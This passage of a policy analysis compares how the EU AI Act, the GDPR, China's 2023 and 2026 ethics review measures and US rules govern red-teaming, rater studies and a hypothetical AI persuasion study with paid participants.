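Red-teaming would almost never qualify. A red-teamer who tries to get racist abuse out of a chatbot is not using it for its intended purpose, and usually works through a test interface. The chatbot probably isn't high-risk either. Even with a hiring tool, feeding it invented résumés to see whether it discriminates is closer to a simulation. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026. Under its preamble, the ban should not block legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides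 a defense. That protects the company from liability but offers no protection to the people who have to look at the results.

Rater studies normally fall outside the articles too, because people who choose the better of two chatbot answers are measuring quality, and the chatbot isn't making a high-risk decision about them. This could change if raters checked a hiring tool's rankings of real applicants during a trial. The raters would then be part of the oversight, and the applicants would be the subjects.

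A trial of a general-purpose chatbot, like OpenAI and MIT's study of loneliness, would not trigger the consent duty in Article 61 of the AI Act, for two reasons. The product was already on the market, while Article 60 covers testing before release, and an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk. Testing an unreleased chatbot on the public wouldn't trigger the duty either, but the Act's pre-market exclusion would no longer apply, so other parts of the Act might, such as its ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation.

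A chatbot company would come under these articles if it built a high-risk product, such as an assistant that interviews job applicants. If the company had also made the underlying model, the European Commission's AI Office would generally supervise it instead of a national authority.

### Data protection law when Article 61 doesn't apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies alongside the AI Act. It imposes much the same duties as the British law derived from it, including having a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one possible basis, but a company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, provided these outweigh the intrusion.

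A company usually needs explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as political opinions, health or ethnicity. One exception covers research that EU or national law provides for. The Omnibus added another, which lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and anonymous or synthetic data won't do. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A lab checking whether its chatbot gives worse answers to some ethnic groups might therefore be able to use data on real people's ethnicity without their consent.

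Consent under the GDPR is also narrower than consent under the AI Act, because it covers the use of a person's data rather than participation in a test. A red-teamer can agree to the storage of a transcript without being told how upsetting the work may be. If the lab collects no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply, however unpleasant the session is.

### China's 2023 measures

China's ethics review rules apply to research rather than products. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2025) in 2023. The measures took effect on December 1, 2023, and expressly cover companies as well as universities and hospitals.

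The measures require review of tests, surveys and observational studies with people as research subjects, and of scientific work that uses personal information. They also cover technology development, whether or not the results are generalizable, so calling a study product testing is a much weaker defense than in the United States. Work that doesn't directly involve people also needs review if it may pose ethical risks to areas such as health, public order or the environment. A committee could therefore examine a test like the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, which recruited no participants but whose AI agents contacted outsiders.

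A company in AI, medicine or the life sciences must have its own ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas, a word the measures leave undefined. Other companies can choose to set one up. A company whose work needs review but that has no suitable committee must commission another organization's committee in writing to review it.

The committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the company. Approval requires a two-thirds vote of the members present, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. For studies of people, the members check recruitment, payment, consent forms, privacy and compensation for injury. Two members can review a study that poses minimal risk, a term the measures define much as the Common Rule does. An ordinary rater study would probably qualify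 for two-member review, if it needed review at all. The committee must review approved work again, generally within a year, and can stop it.

Some work also needs what the measures call expert reconsideration. The 2023 list has seven items, and three bear directly on AI:

- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer social awareness;
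- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

The company's committee reviews such a project first. A provincial authority or national ministry then convenes at least five outside experts, who normally have 30 days to answer. Two-thirds of them must agree. The two stages can take about two months in total. In an emergency, both together should normally take no more than 72 hours.

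### The AI measures of 2026

In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI. They issued the final trial version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026), and the ministry announced it on April 3. The rules took effect when issued.

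Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial translation of the rules. They refer back to the 2023 measures, under which a company's duty to establish a committee depends on whether its research is sensitive. The accompanying commentary overstates this duty by saying that every company developing AI must establish one. Companies without a suitable committee can use new "service centers" that review projects for others. A center may not both review and re-examine the same project.

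Reviewers still have 30 days, and the list for expert re-examination now contains only the three AI items. Applicants can appeal within three working days, but only to the body that turned them down. The new criteria are mostly about technology, such as whether training data is biased, whether users can intervene, and whether a system can handle "open environments". The application no longer has to include a consent form, but a study of recruited people should still need one because the 2023 measures apply to whatever the new ones leave out.

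A project may not need outside expert re-examination if it already comes under China's registration or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and those rules include ethical requirements. This exception could cover many consumer chatbots. The company would still need to carry out its own review.

### One persuasion study in three places

Suppose a private lab pays 2,000 adults to rate their agreement with some government policies, talk to its model for ten minutes, and rate the policies again. The lab has instructed the model to change their minds. The lab uses its own money and hopes to publish what it learns about persuasion in general.

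In California, this is human subjects research under the federal definition, but the Common Rule doesn't require IRB approval or informed consent because there is no federal funding.

In Paris, Articles 60 and 61 probably don't apply, because the lab is studying a general-purpose model. If it were developing a chatbot to win votes, the product would be high-risk, and a trial on real voters before its release would need an approved plan and informed consent. The lab could still argue that an online study with recruited volunteers takes place in a simulated environment. The GDPR applies to the research study if the lab can link answers to individuals. The ratings reveal political opinions, so the lab would probably need explicit consent to use them. The GDPR doesn't require an ethics committee to judge whether the persuasion is acceptable.

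In Beijing, the 2,000 adults are research subjects under the 2023 measures, whoever funds the study. A committee must approve the study, including the consent form. If the lab is developing the model's ability to sway opinion, the project also appears to need expert re-examination, unless the exception for registered systems applies. The application must explain how the lab will announce its results, so reviewers can consider the risks of publication. American IRBs mostly have to ignore those risks.

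### Enforcement and independence

Four months is too short to judge how well authorities enforce Articles 60 and 61. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises and fine it for breaking the rules, and it must publish its decisions on violations, so outsiders should be able to follow its cases. China's 2026 measures refer violations to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information, which makes the measures' own effect harder to trace. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that a pilot in selected regions would explore practical ways to carry out ethics reviews, so the system for AI was evidently still taking shape.

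The main weakness of the EU articles is their narrow coverage, which depends on the product's risk category rather than on what happens to the person. They protect a job applicant from an experimental ranking but not a paid participant from an experimental attempt at manipulation. A product regulator may also know little about research ethics, and its failure to reply can count as approval. However, this design spares thousands of harmless studies an unnecessary review.

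China's rules cover far more, but their reviewers have a conflict of interest. The company pays for its review committee and provides its staff. The measures require the company to let the committee work independently, but a rejected project is still a problem for the committee's employer. It helps that the committee must include outside members and that any individual can complain to the authorities.

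The lack of independence from the state is a more serious problem, because the government also convenes the second set of reviewers. In its introduction to the 2025 draft, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) describes one purpose of the reviews as ensuring that AI does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A model that can sway public opinion may harm the people it talks to or be politically inconvenient, or both. The rules would let a panel in Beijing block the persuasion study to protect either the 2,000 participants or the policies they were asked about.
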